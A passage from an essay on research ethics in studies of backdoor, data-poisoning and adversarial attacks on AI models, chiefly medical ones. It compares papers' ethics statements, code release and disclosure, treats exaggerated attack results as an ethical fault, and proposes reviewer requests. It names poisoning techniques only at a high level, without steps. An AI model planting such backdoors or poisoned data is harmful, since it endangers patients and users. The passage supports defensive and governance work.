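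The lack of reported disclosure may make researchers look more careless than they were. Many of the papers attacked older, freely available models, for which it was unclear whom to warn, and some researchers may have given notice without mentioning it. But readers can't tell which teams were careful unless researchers report what they did.

### Ethics statements compared

Papers on attacks against medical AI vary just as much. Wang and colleagues' 2020 preprint has no ethics statement, and its plans for future work put making the attack harder to detect ahead of building a stronger defence. In the abstract of their 2024 paper on medical foundation models, Hanif and colleagues write that they want to promote safe adoption, then link to their code.

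*When Background Matters*, which studies adversarial attacks rather than backdoors, includes a more informative statement. It acknowledges that someone could use the method to produce convincing but dangerous diagnoses, and reports that medical professionals helped evaluate the results. The team still released its code, arguing in general terms that openness leads to safer systems, but did not explain why publishing the findings alone would not be enough.

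Backdoor papers outside medicine present the release of their code in different ways. *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (2024) cites open science and promises to release the backdoored models along with the code. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) mentions possible misuse, asserts that the benefits of publication far outweigh it, and makes all code and data public. *DETOUR* (2026), which studies systems that detect objects in images, puts its plan to release the code under the heading "Risk Control", but releasing code does not control misuse, even if it may help defenders.

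The most useful of these statements is in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026). It acknowledges that the work gives attackers a way to reach the same success rate with fewer poisoned examples. The researchers worked offline, uploaded nothing to public repositories, and will not publish the poisoned data or tampered models. They also explain that they had nobody to notify because they found no weakness in a specific product. The statement is weakest where it claims that defenders need this information, because it doesn't explain what they should do with it.

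### Exaggeration as an ethical fault

Even a careful experiment can do harm if researchers exaggerate its results, for example by leading hospitals to spend money on the wrong protection. If one hospital in a thousand were attacked each year, a perfect trigger detector would prevent an average of 0.017 missed diagnoses a year at the invented hospital. A second, independent model would catch about 45 of the 50 that occur there even without an attack. A hospital that could afford only one would do far better with the second model, but a headline about a 95% attack success rate could lead it to buy the detector.

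Exaggeration can also make people doubt real warnings. In the St. Jude dispute, experts argued over weak evidence that an implant had crashed, although the devices did have other flaws.

A paper can mislead readers by omitting a baseline, even if every number in it is correct. A reader who attributed the 2D heartbeat network's entire success rate in the 2020 study to the backdoor could overstate the backdoor's effect nearly fivefold.

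A caveat near the end of a paper does not fully correct a misleading abstract, because hospital managers and journalists may read only the abstract. According to Davis and colleagues, a limitations section covers how far readers can trust the results, while an ethics section covers what researchers ought to do. Researchers should address the risk of exaggeration in both, since they can foresee that people will act on their claims.

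Authors can exaggerate in ethics statements too. They have a reason to describe an attack as dangerous when justifying the study, and as fairly harmless when justifying the release of the code. They should use the same estimate of the danger for both. Reviewers can also make a mistake by demanding protection against far-fetched harms. Davis and colleagues ask them to consider real stakeholders rather than "overblown hypothetical" harms, and warn that strict rules could discourage research while attackers continue to improve.

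### Are ethics statements just box-ticking?

Many researchers suspect that compulsory ethics statements produce paperwork and little thought, and there is some evidence for this. Hantke and colleagues report that after the 2025 rule change, USENIX rejected more than 20% of the papers in its first submission round, mainly because they had no ethics section. That figure measures whether authors followed the instructions, not whether their research was ethical. Some junior researchers told Hantke's team that they copied phrases from other papers or had a language model write the section. Even the guide by Davis and colleagues began largely as ChatGPT output, which the team then revised. That doesn't make its advice wrong, but it shows how easily a model can produce a plausible analysis.

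There is also evidence that the statements help. More than half of the 20 researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed said that writing an ethics section made them reflect on their work. One reported thinking more about ethics for USENIX than for any other conference. These are the impressions of volunteers who were probably more interested in ethics than most researchers, and the study did not test whether anyone changed an experiment as a result.

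The best argument for a universal rule came from an interviewee who said that the worst problems occur in papers whose authors don't realise that ethics applies to them. Those authors would not include a statement if it were voluntary. The objection is therefore a reason to ask for better statements, not to abolish them. Instead of "We considered the risks", which anyone can write and which proves nothing, a paper could say "We wrote to the model's developers on March 3 and withheld the trigger program", which a reviewer can check.

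### What reviewers and journals can ask for

Reviewers can prevent some of these problems with a few specific requests. Several would have helped readers of the medical studies described earlier.

| Request | Best placed to ask | Problem it could have exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates and baselines for the same inputs | Any reviewer | Ordinary errors counted as successes in the 2020 heartbeat study |
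| Each patient's images in only one set, divided before augmentation | Medical-imaging reviewers | Possible leakage in the 2020 brain-scan test |
| An explanation of figures that match those in an earlier version | Journal editors | The same results for EEG and MRI networks |
| A list of all the access an attacker needs | Security reviewers | The claim that hackers need only reach the CT scanner |
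| A test of whether clinicians notice the trigger | Medical-imaging reviewers | An X-ray explanation map that no radiologist assessed |
| Dates of any warnings, and reasons for releasing or withholding each item | Any editor | Code released without an explanation |

USENIX already requires papers on machine-learning security to describe the attacker, the parts of the system under threat, and how general and practical the attack is. A medical-imaging journal could adopt the same requirement and add questions about patients and clinicians, which its reviewers are better qualified to judge.

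A short checklist with room for explanation would make the rules easier to follow, as several researchers suggested in interviews with Hantke and colleagues. Conference ethics committees normally see only the papers that reviewers flag, so they can miss a problem that a technical reviewer overlooks. One interviewee proposed that committees also check a random sample of papers.

Even a good committee sees a paper only after the researchers have finished the experiments. It can stop them from releasing a tampered model, but it can't undo an upload to a public site or a test on a working hospital system. Hantke and colleagues point to proposals for registering studies in advance, as medical researchers already do. For an attack study, the registered plan could name the data, the systems the team will test and the material it expects to withhold, while there is still time to change them.
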